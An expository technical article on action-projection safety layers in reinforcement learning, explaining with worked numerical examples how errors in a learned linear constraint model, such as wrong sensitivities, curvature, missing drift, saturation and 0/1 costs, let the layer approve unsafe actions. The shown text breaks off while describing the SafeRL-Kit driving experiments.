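# How errors in learned constraint models lead action projection to approve unsafe actions

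## How a safety layer uses a learned model to correct an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trial and error. At each time step, the program observes the state of the system, such as the position and speed of a robot, and uses a policy (a function from states to actions) to choose an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Errors during training do little harm in a video game, but they can wreck a robot or a cooling plant.

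Engineers often put a safety layer between the policy and the system. The layer takes the action that the policy proposes and uses a model to predict whether a constrained quantity, such as a temperature, would stay within its limit. The action passes unchanged if the model predicts that it is safe; otherwise, the layer substitutes the closest action that the model predicts to be safe. This is called action projection because, in mathematics, projection means finding the closest point in a permitted set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes safety layers of this kind as widely used in reinforcement learning. Some of them use a neural network model learned from data, and errors in that model can lead the layer to approve an action that breaks the constraint.

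### A ball in a box

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) built a safety layer on a learned model. One of their tests used a simulated ball in a box. The ball has to stay close to a target that jumps to a new random place every two seconds. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity, and a noisy reading of the target's position. The policy's action sets the ball's velocity, and the episode ends as soon as the ball leaves the box.

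Each wall gives one constraint, which requires a measured safety signal c̄(s) to stay at or below a limit C. Here the signal expresses how close the ball is to the wall. For the right-hand wall of a box that runs from 0 to 1, the signal can be the ball's horizontal coordinate. The headroom, C − c̄(s), is how much the signal may still rise. In a data center, the signal would be a temperature or a pressure, and the formulas below would look the same.

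### The linear safety-signal model

The layer has to predict the signal one step ahead, in the next state s′, for any action a that it might consider. Dalal and colleagues use the approximation

c̄(s′) ≈ c̄(s) + ĝ(s)ᵀa.

The vector ĝ(s) has one entry for each component of the action. Each entry estimates the sensitivity, which is how much the next signal changes per unit change in that component. The hat distinguishes this learned estimate from the true sensitivity g(s). If the ball moves at velocity a for a tenth of a second, its coordinate changes by 0.1a, so g(s) is 0.1. The product ĝ(s)ᵀa multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A small neural network computes ĝ from the state, so the model can depend on the state in a complicated way, but for any given state it is a straight-line function of the action.

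Training needs only a log of transitions (s, a, s′). The network's weights w are those that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors over the log:

Σ [c̄(s′) − c̄(s) − ĝ(s; w)ᵀa]².

Training the network doesn't require knowing which policy produced the log, which helps in plants where human operators and old control software made the decisions. The network also has much less to learn than a full simulator would, because it predicts only one signal in the next state.

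The formula has no term for changes that occur without the action, so when a is zero, the predicted signal equals the current one. This works for the ball, which stops when its commanded velocity is zero, but less well for a coasting vehicle. Newer designs often include a drift term for these changes. *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) limits a quadrotor's tilt with a prediction that adds an action-independent part to a part proportional to the motor torque, and derives both from the equations of motion instead of learning them. Adding a drift term to c̄(s) does not change the rest of the method.

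Dalal and colleagues chose a linear model after a more flexible one proved impractical. They first tried a network that took the state and the action together and could be nonlinear in both. It corrected unsafe actions, but finding the closest safe action required gradient descent at every decision, with a step size that was hard to choose and no guarantee of finding the best answer. In the earlier *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) wrote a robot arm's constraints by hand instead of learning them, and passed them to a numerical solver inside the network. The linear model needs neither hand-written constraints nor a numerical solver.

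### The projection formula

Write μ for the action that the policy proposes. The safety layer solves

minimize ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c̄(s) + ĝ(s)ᵀa ≤ C,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. With a single constraint, and a sensitivity estimate that is not zero, the solution fits on one line:

a* = μ − [(ĝᵀμ + c̄ − C) / ‖ĝ‖²]⁺ ĝ.

The bracket [z]⁺ equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The numerator inside it is the predicted excess, the amount by which the proposed action would push the predicted signal over the limit C. If the excess is negative, the bracket is zero and the layer leaves the proposal unchanged. If the excess is positive, the layer moves the action in the direction −ĝ, which lowers the predicted signal fastest per unit of change in the action, until the excess is gone. The predicted signal then equals C exactly, so the constraint is active and the corrected action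 has no predicted headroom left.

Suppose a ball moves in a plane toward a slanting wall. The signal is 0.5 and the limit is 1, so the headroom is 0.5. The learned sensitivity is ĝ = (0.6, 0.8), which points straight at the wall, and the policy proposes μ = (1, 1). The calculation runs as follows:

- Predicted change under the proposal: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4
- Predicted next signal: 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9, an excess of 0.9
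- Squared length of ĝ: 0.36 + 0.64 = 1
- Corrected action: a* = (1, 1) − 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.46, 0.28)
- Predicted next signal after correction: 0.5 + 0.276 + 0.224 = 1

The correction cuts the speed toward the wall from 1.4 to 0.5 and leaves the speed along the wall at 0.2. For a slower proposal such as (0.3, 0.2), the model predicts a next signal of 0.84, and the layer would not alter the proposal.

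The one-line solution holds only if no more than one constraint is active at the corrected action. Dalal and colleagues assume this, compute the bracket for every constraint and apply the correction with the largest value. They argue that a moving object usually has one nearest obstacle, and they report no trouble near corners. But *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) shows that correcting for one constraint can violate another that the proposal satisfied, which can happen when the two constraints push the action in opposing directions. Suppose the second component of the action in the example also had to be at least 0.5. The proposal (1, 1) meets that condition, but the corrected action (0.46, 0.28) does not. The closest action that satisfies both constraints is about (0.17, 0.5). The one-line solution can fail in this way even when ĝ has no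 errors. Goel therefore checks whether its answer satisfies all the constraints and is the closest action that does, and searches over combinations of active constraints if it fails either check. Cesareo and colleagues run a search of this kind at every step, over 26 combinations for five constraints.

### The original experiment

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. Two used the ball, one in one dimension and the other in three. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target by firing its thrusters, in a corridor in one task and in a diamond-shaped arena in the other. For each task, they collected 1,000 episodes of random actions, fitted the sensitivity networks to this data once, and then trained a policy with the layer in place. A single hidden layer of ten neurons was enough for each network.

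The experiments compared the safety layer with the same learning algorithm alone and with reward shaping, in which the program loses reward for coming near a wall. With reward shaping, the policy must break the constraint a number of times before it can learn from the penalty. A significant share of episodes still ended at a wall with each of the six penalty-zone widths tested. With the safety layer, there were no violations in any of the four tasks, across all ten random seeds, and the policies also learned faster. In the spaceship tasks, where each contact with a wall sends the ship back to a new start far from the target, only the version with the safety layer learned to reach the target reliably.

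The absence of violations is good evidence that the whole arrangement, including the gap between the limits C and the walls, worked on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that the model's predictions were accurate, because the limits lay inside the walls and only contact with a wall counted as a violation. The limits were 0.1 inside a box of width 1 for the ball, and 0.05 inside a corridor of width 1 for the spaceship. A ball that drifted from 0.90 to 0.95 would therefore exceed its limit without being counted. The paper also notes that a lower prediction error on held-out data did not always give a safer layer.

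They also assumed that actions have short-term consequences, so changing the action in one step, or in a few, is enough to keep the signal within its limit. For systems with inertia, they relied on the gap to provide time to brake. Markgraf and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an action is safe only if some policy can still satisfy the constraints at all later times. The one-step formula does not check for this. A spaceship can be within its limit after the next step but already be moving too fast to stop before crossing it.

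### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions, which come from control theory, lead to almost the same calculation. A control barrier function h is a function of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and negative elsewhere, and a rule limits how fast it may fall. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule as ḣ ≥ −α(h), where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and requires that at least one action satisfy it in every state in the region of interest. The rule lets h fall quickly far inside the safe set but not at all at the boundary. Many mechanical systems are control-affine, meaning they move according to ẋ = f(x) + G(x)a, where x is the state and a is the action. For these systems the rule becomes ∇hᵀf(x) + ∇hᵀG(x)a ≥ −α(h), which is linear in the action, so the smallest change to a proposed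 action again has a one-line solution when there is one constraint and no bound on the action. For systems that move in time steps, *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the rule as h(s′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(s), where 0 < γ ≤ 1. If h is the headroom C − c̄(s), then γ = 1 gives the constraint of Dalal and colleagues, while γ = 0.5 lets each step use at most half of the headroom and would cap the next signal in the ball example at 0.75.

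The two lines of work have since merged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) protects a simulated four-legged robot with a network that estimates whether the robot will avoid a fall during the next several steps. The paper applies a barrier rule to that estimate, replaces the estimate with a straight-line approximation around the proposed action, and gets a formula very close to the one above.

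### What it means to certify an action

A safety layer certifies an action when c̄(s) + ĝ(s)ᵀa ≤ C. This check uses only the current signal, the limit and the model's output, so it shows that the model predicts safety, and that prediction can be wrong if the model is inaccurate. The guarantees of barrier theory have a similar condition. Ames and colleagues prove that a controller that always obeys the barrier rule keeps the system in the safe set, but the proof applies to the system as modeled, and they note that noise and modeling errors might push a real system out. *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), which uses a linear approximation of a barrier rule, disclaims any theoretical guarantee of perfect safety for the same reason. Ju and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the model and the true dynamics can make the projection correct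 actions in an inconsistent direction.

The method can work well with a good model. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flew a barrier-based filter on a modified F-16 in fourteen test scenarios. The filter kept the aircraft within its limits even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. It blends the pilot's command with a backup maneuver instead of projecting the command, but it also needs a dynamical model of the aircraft.

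A certificate shows that an action satisfies the constraints in the model, but the system can still exceed its limits, as the quadrotor of Cesareo and colleagues did. On the flight path used in training, their exact solver kept the tilt within its 60-degree limit in every episode. When they started the quadrotor far from that path, the roll angle reached 99.9 degrees, although at every step the solver had found a torque that satisfied all the constraints in the model. They do not say how much of the overshoot came from prediction error and how much from other causes, such as motors that could not deliver the torque. The corrected action (0.46, 0.28) has the same kind of certificate, and its predicted signal is exactly 1, which leaves no margin for error in ĝ.

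## Why a violation equals the model's error at the corrected action

The prediction error at an action a is the true next signal minus the predicted one:

e(a) = c̄(s′) − [c̄(s) + ĝ(s)ᵀa].

After a correction, the predicted signal equals C. The true next signal is therefore C + e(a*), which gives

c̄(s′) − C = e(a*).

The signal exceeds the limit by exactly the error if the error is positive, and stays below the limit by the error's magnitude if it is negative. The identity holds for any system and any model because it depends only on the definition of the error and on the constraint being active.

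The identity also shows that a single step is safe if the model does not underpredict the signal at the action the layer executes, even if it is badly wrong about every other action. This is a weaker condition than the one in *Neural Barriers* (2026), which combines a barrier function with a neural network that learns changes in a robot's dynamics, and states that a guarantee would in principle need accurate predictions at all times.

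### The parts of the error

The true next signal is the current signal plus three changes:

c̄(s′) = c̄(s) + b(s) + g(s)ᵀa + r(s, a).

Here b(s) is the change that occurs when the action is zero, g(s) is the true sensitivity at zero action, and r(s, a) is the curvature, which is zero if the signal responds to the action in a straight line. Subtracting the model's prediction gives

e(a*) = b(s) + (g − ĝ)ᵀa* + r(s, a*).

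If the model has a drift term b̂(s), the baseline part of the error changes from b(s) to b(s) − b̂(s). This part is the same for every action, while the sensitivity part depends on the action's size and direction. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, split the error in the predicted rate of change of a barrier function into the same two parts. Their error has no curvature part because they assume a control-affine system. The dangerous sign of the error is reversed in their setting because the barrier function falls as the system approaches the limit.

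In the ball example, the signal was 0.5, the limit was 1, the learned sensitivity was (0.6, 0.8) and the corrected action was (0.46, 0.28). Suppose there is no drift or curvature. The outcome then depends on the true sensitivity:

- If g = (0.9, 0.8), the next signal is 0.5 + 0.414 + 0.224 = 1.138, a violation of 0.138.
- If g = (0.3, 0.8), the next signal is 0.5 + 0.138 + 0.224 = 0.862, which is safe.
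- If g = (0.444, 1.056), the next signal is 1.000 and there is no violation.

In all three cases, the error g − ĝ has length 0.3. The last error causes no violation because it is perpendicular to a*, so their dot product is zero. An error of this length causes the largest violation, 0.16, when it points in the same direction as a*. The length of the error alone therefore cannot show whether an action is safe.

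A baseline error adds to these results. If the floor slopes so that the ball rolls 0.05 toward the wall each step, all three signals rise by 0.05, and the case with the perpendicular error now has a violation.

### When half of the corrected actions are unsafe

Suppose the error at the corrected action is symmetric around zero. It is then positive half the time, so about half of the corrected actions exceed the limit. A more accurate model makes these violations smaller but not less frequent.

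*Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) proves a similar result in statistics. It considers an optimizer that chooses parameters, such as a classifier's, subject to a constraint on an average, such as a fairness requirement. The optimizer estimates the average from n samples and picks the best parameters that satisfy the estimated constraint. As n grows, the probability that these parameters violate the true constraint approaches one half, while the typical size of the violation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes smooth functions, a unique best solution and a constraint that restricts that solution.

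For a safety layer, the argument requires that the constraint is active, the limit includes no margin, the error has a median of zero among the actions that the layer corrects, and an error of exactly zero is rare. Dalal and colleagues' experiment had no violations, which is consistent with these conditions because the gap between their limits and the walls served as a margin.

The condition on the median is stricter than it looks, because symmetric errors in ĝ do not guarantee symmetric errors at a*. Suppose the true sensitivity is (0.6, 0.8), the headroom is 0.5 and the policy proposes (1, 1). Training is equally likely to produce the estimates (0.45, 1.05) and (0.75, 0.55), which have equal and opposite errors. With the first estimate, the corrected action is (0.66, 0.20) and the true next signal is 1.05. With the second, the corrected action is (0.31, 0.49) and the true next signal is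 1.08, so both signals exceed the limit. This happens because the projection cuts most from the component whose sensitivity the model overestimates and leaves more of the component whose sensitivity it underestimates. The resulting bias toward violation shrinks with the square of the error in ĝ, so it matters mainly for poor models.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a related bias in estimates of long-run cost. When the estimates contain zero-mean noise, an algorithm that prefers actions with low estimated cost tends to choose actions whose cost it has underestimated. The paper finds this underestimation in two standard algorithms and links it to constraint violations in high-cost regions.

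### Insufficient and missed corrections

So far, the layer has detected an unsafe proposal but made an insufficient correction. It can also fail to detect an unsafe proposal. In the ball example, suppose the policy proposes (0.5, 0.2). The model predicts a next signal of 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.16 = 0.96, so the layer leaves the proposal unchanged. If the true sensitivity is (0.9, 0.8), the signal reaches 1.11.

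The violation is then smaller than the error, because the model had predicted some unused headroom:

violation = prediction error − unused predicted headroom = 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11.

A corrected action has no predicted headroom left, so any positive error causes a violation. An uncorrected action is unsafe only if the error exceeds its predicted headroom. Missed corrections are harder to find afterwards because a log of the layer's interventions does not contain them.

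Whether the layer misses a correction or makes an insufficient one depends partly on the proposed action. Suppose an action has one component, a true sensitivity of 1 and headroom of 0.5, and the learned sensitivity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2. If the policy proposes 1, the layer always intervenes, and half of its corrections are insufficient. If the policy proposes 0.51, the layer intervenes only when the learned sensitivity exceeds about 0.98, so it misses the correction in about 45% of cases and corrects too little in about 5%. Half of the cases still violate the limit, but only about 9% of the corrected actions do. A low violation rate among corrected actions can therefore mean that the layer fails to correct many unsafe proposals.

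### Scaling errors and the sign of the headroom

A model may get the direction of the sensitivity right and its size wrong. Write ĝ = kg, so that k below 1 is an underestimate and k above 1 an overestimate, and write H for the headroom. After a correction, the predicted change kgᵀa* equals H, so the true change gᵀa* equals H/k. With no other errors, the violation is

c̄(s′) − C = H(1/k − 1).

The table gives the true next signal for a limit of 1, a true sensitivity of (0.6, 0.8) and a proposal of (1, 1).

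| Current signal | Headroom | k = 0.5 | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.25 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.125 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

When headroom is positive, underestimating the sensitivity is dangerous because the layer permits too large a move toward the limit. Negative headroom means the signal has already passed the limit and the action has to bring it back. Overestimating the sensitivity is then dangerous, because the layer overpredicts how far a small action will move the signal back. An engineer who multiplies every sensitivity by 1.25 to be cautious would therefore make recovery from a violation less reliable.

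At zero headroom, the layer removes all predicted motion toward the limit, so the corrected action depends on the direction of the learned sensitivity ĝ but not on its size. For example, if the true sensitivity is (0.6, 0.8) and ĝ is (0.8, 0.6), the layer changes the proposed action (1, 1) to (−0.12, 0.16), which raises the signal by 0.056. Doubling ĝ to (1.6, 1.2) gives the same action and the same violation.

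If the model includes drift, H in the formula is the headroom that remains after the predicted drift. For example, a vehicle at 0.9 with a limit of 1 has headroom of 0.1 before drift. If it will coast forward by 0.2, its headroom after drift is -0.1, so it has to brake by at least 0.1 to stay within the limit. Overestimating the brakes is then dangerous even though the vehicle is still within its limit.

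Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, find a similar pattern in continuous time. They multiply the whole control signal by an unknown gain, which has the same effect as scaling the true sensitivity by that factor. If the drift at the boundary is safe but the original controller pushes the system outward, their safety filter tolerates a drop in the gain of up to half. If the drift is unsafe and the original controller pushes inward, the gain can increase without limit. When both push outward, any gain of at least one half is safe. These results assume no outside disturbances and apply to a particular class of controllers. Those controllers tolerate some overestimates of the sensitivity that would cause a violation under the one-step formula.

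### Sensitivities with the wrong sign

If k is negative, the model predicts that the signal will fall when it will actually rise. With positive headroom, the layer then passes every proposal that moves toward the wall, because the model predicts that the proposal moves away from it.

When the headroom is negative, the correction itself makes the violation worse. Suppose that the signal is 1.2, the limit is 1, k is −1 and the policy proposes to do nothing. The layer chooses an action that lowers the predicted signal by 0.2, but the true signal rises by 0.2 to 1.4. If the policy keeps proposing to do nothing, the next correction will be larger, because the headroom has fallen from −0.2 to −0.4.

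One wrong sign in the learned sensitivity can be enough to turn a safe proposal into an unsafe action. In one example, the true sensitivity is (0.6, 0.8), the learned one is (0.6, −0.8), the current signal is 0.5 and the proposal is (1.2, −0.4). The proposal would bring the signal to 0.90, but the model predicts 1.54. The layer therefore changes the action to (0.876, 0.032), and the true signal reaches 1.05. A correction raises the true signal whenever gᵀĝ is negative, that is, when the true sensitivity g and the learned sensitivity ĝ point more than 90 degrees apart.

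### Why average regression error is a poor measure of safety

Training minimizes a squared prediction error, which differs from the error that causes violations in three ways. It averages over all logged states, including those far from any limit. It uses the logged actions, which are usually not the corrected actions. It also penalizes overpredictions and underpredictions of the same size equally.

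The sign of the error alone can have a large effect on violations. Suppose one model always predicts a signal 0.1 too high, while another is equally likely to be 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low. The first model's mean squared error is 100 times larger, but none of its corrected actions exceeds the limit, while half of the second model's exceed it by 0.01. Which model is better depends on how much harm a violation of 0.01 does and how much the constant overprediction reduces reward.

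When Dalal and colleagues drew one random action per episode and held it fixed, the sensitivity network had better regression accuracy than when they drew a new action at every step, but the safety layer performed worse. They attribute this to less exploratory data, but they do not test that explanation or give figures for the difference.

One possible explanation, inferred from the form of the model, is that holding the action fixed mixes up its effect with that of the state. Suppose a spaceship is under constant thrust. A unit of thrust moves it 0.01 toward the wall in the current step, and the speed already built up by the same thrust moves it another 0.04. The model has no drift term, so regression assigns the whole 0.05 to the current thrust. The predictions fit the log well, but the estimated sensitivity is five times too high, and reverse thrust will deliver only a fifth of the predicted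 braking. If the thrust instead changes randomly at every step, it is no longer correlated with the speed. The drift then becomes unexplained error, which lowers the regression's accuracy, but the estimated sensitivity stays close to 0.01.

For the ball, the sensitivity estimate could be wrong for a different reason. The ball's state includes its velocity, and when the action is fixed, the velocity soon matches the action. The log then pairs each velocity with only one action, such as (1, 1, 0). If the true sensitivity is (0.1, 0, 0), the estimate (0.05, 0.05, 0) fits that action perfectly but predicts only half of the true change for the action (1, 0, 0), which moves the ball straight toward the wall. The fixed-action data may also have contained too few different actions, since 1,000 episodes provide only 1,000. Testing each network on actions drawn independently of the state would help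 show whether its sensitivities were wrong.

Other measures of accuracy can mislead in a similar way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns a cost function from pairwise comparisons of trajectories and from labels marking them as safe or unsafe. A learned function can rank and classify every trajectory correctly yet still underestimate the average cost if a few trajectories have very high costs, which makes a limit on the average cost too loose. The paper changes the training loss to reduce this underestimation.

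A more direct test is to run the safety filter and measure the outcomes. *V-OCBF* (2025) does this on a simulated vehicle with known dynamics. Over 500 episodes, the filter had a safety score of 98.28 when its projection used learned dynamics and 99.52 when it used the true dynamics. With the same learned dynamics in the projection, a barrier function that was also trained through them scored lower, at 94.64. The dynamics model's regression error could not have revealed this difference, because it measures the model and not how the filter uses it.

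### Training for one-sided errors and better decisions

If underpredicting the signal is worse than overpredicting it, the training loss can penalize underprediction more. *LexiSafe* (2026) uses an asymmetric loss to avoid underestimating long-run costs. An asymmetric squared loss multiplies the squared error by ξ when the prediction is too low and by 1 − ξ when it is too high, with ξ between 0.5 and 1. If the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1, minimizing ordinary squared error gives a prediction of 0.5, while minimizing the asymmetric loss with ξ = 0.9 gives 0.9.

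This works less well for the linear safety-signal model. The model has no intercept, so if ĝᵀa is too high for some action a, it is too low by the same amount for the opposite action −a. If the log contains opposite actions equally often, with the same noise distribution, an asymmetric loss has its minimum at the true sensitivity and adds no protection. A state-dependent drift term would solve this, because it can raise the prediction for all actions at once.

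Luneau (2024), in *Conservative Surrogate Models for Optimization with the Active Subspace Method*, raises the prediction in this way for engineering design problems. He adds a constant to the training data for a constraint and increases that constant until the model overestimates the constraint with a chosen probability. Wherever the model overestimates the constraint, a design that satisfies the predicted constraint also satisfies the true one. The added constant makes the model less accurate, and his bound on the average error grows in proportion to it.

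Another approach trains the model on the decisions that its predictions produce. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2025) does this for optimization problems with unknown quantities in the constraints. During training, its method, Odece, solves each problem with the predicted quantities and checks the solution against the true values. If the solution breaks a true constraint, a penalty pushes the model toward predictions that would have ruled it out. This penalty alone could teach the model to reject almost everything, so a second penalty applies when the predictions rule out the best decision. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets how much avoiding violations matters relative to keeping good decisions available.

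They tested the method on three problems. Two involved packing items under three capacity limits, with either the weights or the capacities unknown. In the third, a factory had to buy enough copper and zinc at the lowest cost from ores of unknown composition. Models trained on mean squared error produced decisions that broke a constraint in 33%, 60% and 53% of cases, respectively. With α = 0.8, the rates fell to 6%, 4% and 18%, but the decisions that satisfied the constraints were further from the best possible ones. The rates for mean squared error are near one half, although the assumptions behind the one-half result do not hold exactly, because the packing problems have several constraints and each item is either packed or left out.

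Mandi and colleagues know the true constraint for every training example, so they can check any decision the model produces. A log of transitions gives the true signal only for the action taken, so applying this method to a safety layer would require a simulator or new measurements with the layer running to score corrected actions. Taylor and colleagues collect such measurements over several rounds. In each round, they run the current controller, add the results to the data, refit the model and build the next controller from it. They also limit how much each new controller relies on the learned model, because the controller may take the system into states where the model's estimates are inaccurate.

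## Linearization error in strongly nonlinear systems

A safety layer can approve an unsafe action even when its learned sensitivity is exactly right, because many systems respond nonlinearly to the action, while the model is linear in the action. The difference between the system's actual response and the model's prediction is then the linearization error, r(s, a) in the formulas above. More data does not eliminate this error, because the model has no nonlinear terms in the action.

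### A bound on the linearization error

Taylor's theorem limits the size of the linearization error:

|r(s, a)| ≤ ½L‖a‖².

The constant L bounds the curvature (the second derivative of the next signal along any direction in action space) for all actions between zero and a. The error bound grows with the square of the action's size, so halving the action cuts the bound to a quarter. If the action is a velocity command, halving the time between decisions also cuts the bound to a quarter, because the ball moves half as far in each step.

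In the ball example, suppose that the learned sensitivity (0.6, 0.8) is correct and the curvature is 1 in every direction. The true next signal is then 0.5 + gᵀa + ½‖a‖². The layer still chooses a* = (0.46, 0.28), because it uses only the sensitivity:

- Squared length of a*: 0.2116 + 0.0784 = 0.29
- Linearization error: ½ × 1 × 0.29 = 0.145
- True next signal: 1 + 0.145 = 1.145

The violation is 0.145, and more training examples would not change it. With a curvature of −1, the next signal would be 0.855 and the action would be safe.

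The sign of the curvature often depends on the obstacle's shape. Suppose a ball is in a round room of radius 1, the signal is its distance from the center, and the ball starts exactly at the limit of 1. A straight move of 0.3 tangent to the wall has no component toward the wall, so the linear model predicts no change and the layer approves the move. The ball ends up √(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 1.044 from the center, outside the room. Around a round pillar, the curvature has the opposite sign, and the same move takes the ball farther from the surface than the model predicts. Flat walls produce no curvature when the action sets the velocity, so there was almost no linearization error in the ball tests of Dalal and colleagues.

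Regression fits a line to the logged actions, and the slope of that line can differ from the slope at zero. With constant curvature, the two slopes agree if the log contains opposite actions equally often. But if an action has one component and the logged values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, regression estimates the sensitivity as g + 0.375L. The model then overpredicts the signal for actions below 0.75, which is safe, and underpredicts it for actions above 0.75. A log that resembles the corrected actions would reduce the error for those actions and increase it elsewhere.

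An engineer can separate linearization error from error caused by too little data by training both a linear model and a network that is nonlinear in the action on increasingly long logs. If the linear model's error on held-out data levels off while the nonlinear network keeps improving, the gap between them is probably linearization error. Dalal and colleagues found no benefit from continuing to train their sensitivity networks during reinforcement learning. Linearization may have kept the networks from improving further, or they may already have been accurate enough.

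Ju and colleagues take the slope at the proposed action μ instead of at zero action, which changes the bound to ½L‖a* − μ‖². Small corrections then have small errors, but large ones can have larger errors than before. In the example, the slope at (1, 1) is (1.6, 1.8) and the predicted signal there is 2.9, which is exact. The layer moves the action to about (0.48, 0.41), where the true next signal is 1.31. The violation is double that of the earlier action (0.46, 0.28) because the correction has length 0.79, while the earlier action was only 0.54 from zero.

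### The missing drift term

The 2018 model has no drift term, so it leaves out the coasting of a moving body. No choice of network weights can fix this, because the model always multiplies the network's output by the action. This is strictly a baseline error, not a linearization error, though the two are easy to confuse in experiments.

Suppose a spaceship is at position 0.9 and moves toward a wall at speed 1, with a limit of 0.95 and a step of a tenth of a second. Its thrust a can range from −1 to 1. The physics gives

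next position = 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.005a.

The 0.1 is the distance the ship coasts during the step, and thrust changes its position by at most 0.005. Even with a perfect sensitivity of 0.005, the model without drift predicts a position of at most 0.905, so the layer approves every thrust, including full thrust toward the wall. The ship ends up between 0.995 and 1.005.

A drift term would make this prediction exact, but it would not save the ship, because the layer would then require a thrust of −10 or lower, which the engine cannot deliver. The ship needs a distance of 0.5 to stop from speed 1 at full braking, so it should have started to brake at 0.45.

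Two designs from 2026 include drift but still treat the response to the action as linear. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) fits a control-affine model to unknown dynamics and adds an allowance for the model's uncertainty to the safety constraint. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a local linear model of the dynamics to recorded transitions, then finds the closest action that leads to a safe state. Curvature in the response remains a source of error in both.

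### Contacts, saturation, delays and 0/1 costs

The bound ½L‖a‖² is useful only if L is finite and reasonably small, and contact can make L infinite. Suppose a gripper's finger is 2 mm from an object, each unit of action closes the finger by 10 mm, and each millimeter of compression adds one newton of force. The force is zero up to an action of 0.2, then rises by 10 newtons per unit of action. The slope changes abruptly at 0.2, so the curvature there is infinite. If the logged actions are spread evenly between −1 (opening) and 1 (closing), regression estimates a sensitivity of about 3.5 newtons per unit. With a limit of 5 newtons, the layer approves an action of 1 because it predicts a force of about 3.5 newtons, but the true force is 8 newtons.

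A signal can also have a kink without any physical contact. Dalal and colleagues suggest replacing the distances to two walls with the smaller of the two, which removes one constraint. In a corner where both walls are equally close, a ball that moves toward either wall and away from the other by the same amount reduces this smaller distance, but a linear model that treats both walls alike predicts no change. The suggestion worked about as well as separate constraints in their simplest task, a ball on a line, where the kink is harmless because it lies midway between the walls, as far as the ball can be from both.

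Actuators saturate, so a motor commanded beyond its maximum torque delivers only that maximum. Suppose each unit of delivered action changes the signal by 0.1, the motor delivers at most one unit in either direction, and the log contains commands spread evenly between −2 and 2. A linear regression on this log includes the saturated commands and estimates a sensitivity of 0.069, which underestimates the effect of small actions and overestimates the effect of large ones. If the signal is 0.05 below the limit, the layer permits an action of 0.73, which raises the signal by 0.073 and violates the constraint. If the signal is 0.12 above the limit, the layer commands −1.75, but the motor delivers only −1 and the signal remains 0.02 too high. Limiting the projection to actions the motor can deliver prevents the layer from relying on corrections that won't occur, but may leave no action that satisfies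 the constraint.

Delays, by contrast, push the one-step sensitivity toward zero. Insulin lowers blood glucose only after some time, so the next reading barely depends on the current dose. The length of a correction is the predicted excess divided by the estimated sensitivity, ‖ĝ‖, so an excess of 1 with a sensitivity of 0.01 requires a change of 100 units. Most of that change acts after the step that the model predicts. *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling* (Dawood, Siddiquie et al., 2025) includes a simulated glucose task with such delays. Its method uses estimates of long-run cost instead of a one-step model, and it had fewer violations and higher reward than the four methods it was compared with.

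Many benchmarks provide a cost that is 1 after an unsafe transition and 0 otherwise, rather than a continuous signal. As a function of the action, this cost is a step, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump. Suppose that an acceleration above 0.5 would take a car over the speed limit, and the log spreads accelerations evenly between −1 and 1. Regression fits a slope of 0.56 to the step. If the layer allows a predicted cost of at most 0.02, it rejects every acceleration above 0.036, even though those up to 0.5 are safe. Now suppose that steering more than 0.5 to the left or right takes the car off the road. The two sides cancel in the regression, so the fitted slope is zero and the layer approves every steering angle.

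With a 0/1 cost, the prediction also starts from 0 whether the car is far below the speed limit or just under it. The sensitivity network can still use the speed in the state to adjust the slope, but the current cost no longer shows how close the car is to the limit. Dalal and colleagues designed the model for temperatures, pressures and distances, and relied on the smoothness of such quantities.

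### SafeRL-Kit: the safety layer on two driving tasks

An early independent test of the layer combined several of these difficulties. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared five safe reinforcement learning methods on two driving tasks with 0/1 costs. In SpeedLimit, a simulated race car earns reward for driving forward and incurs a cost of 1 at every step where it exceeds 1.5 meters per second. Episodes last up to 500 steps, and a policy trained without constraints exceeded the limit at nearly every step. In MetaDrive, a car has to reach markers on a road with other traffic, and it incurs a cost of 1 for colliding or leaving the road.

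They used the linear model with the previous step's cost as its baseline and no drift term. Unlike Dalal and colleagues, they trained it together with the policy, after a warm-up phase, because they worried that data from an earlier policy would no longer match the states the policy visited.

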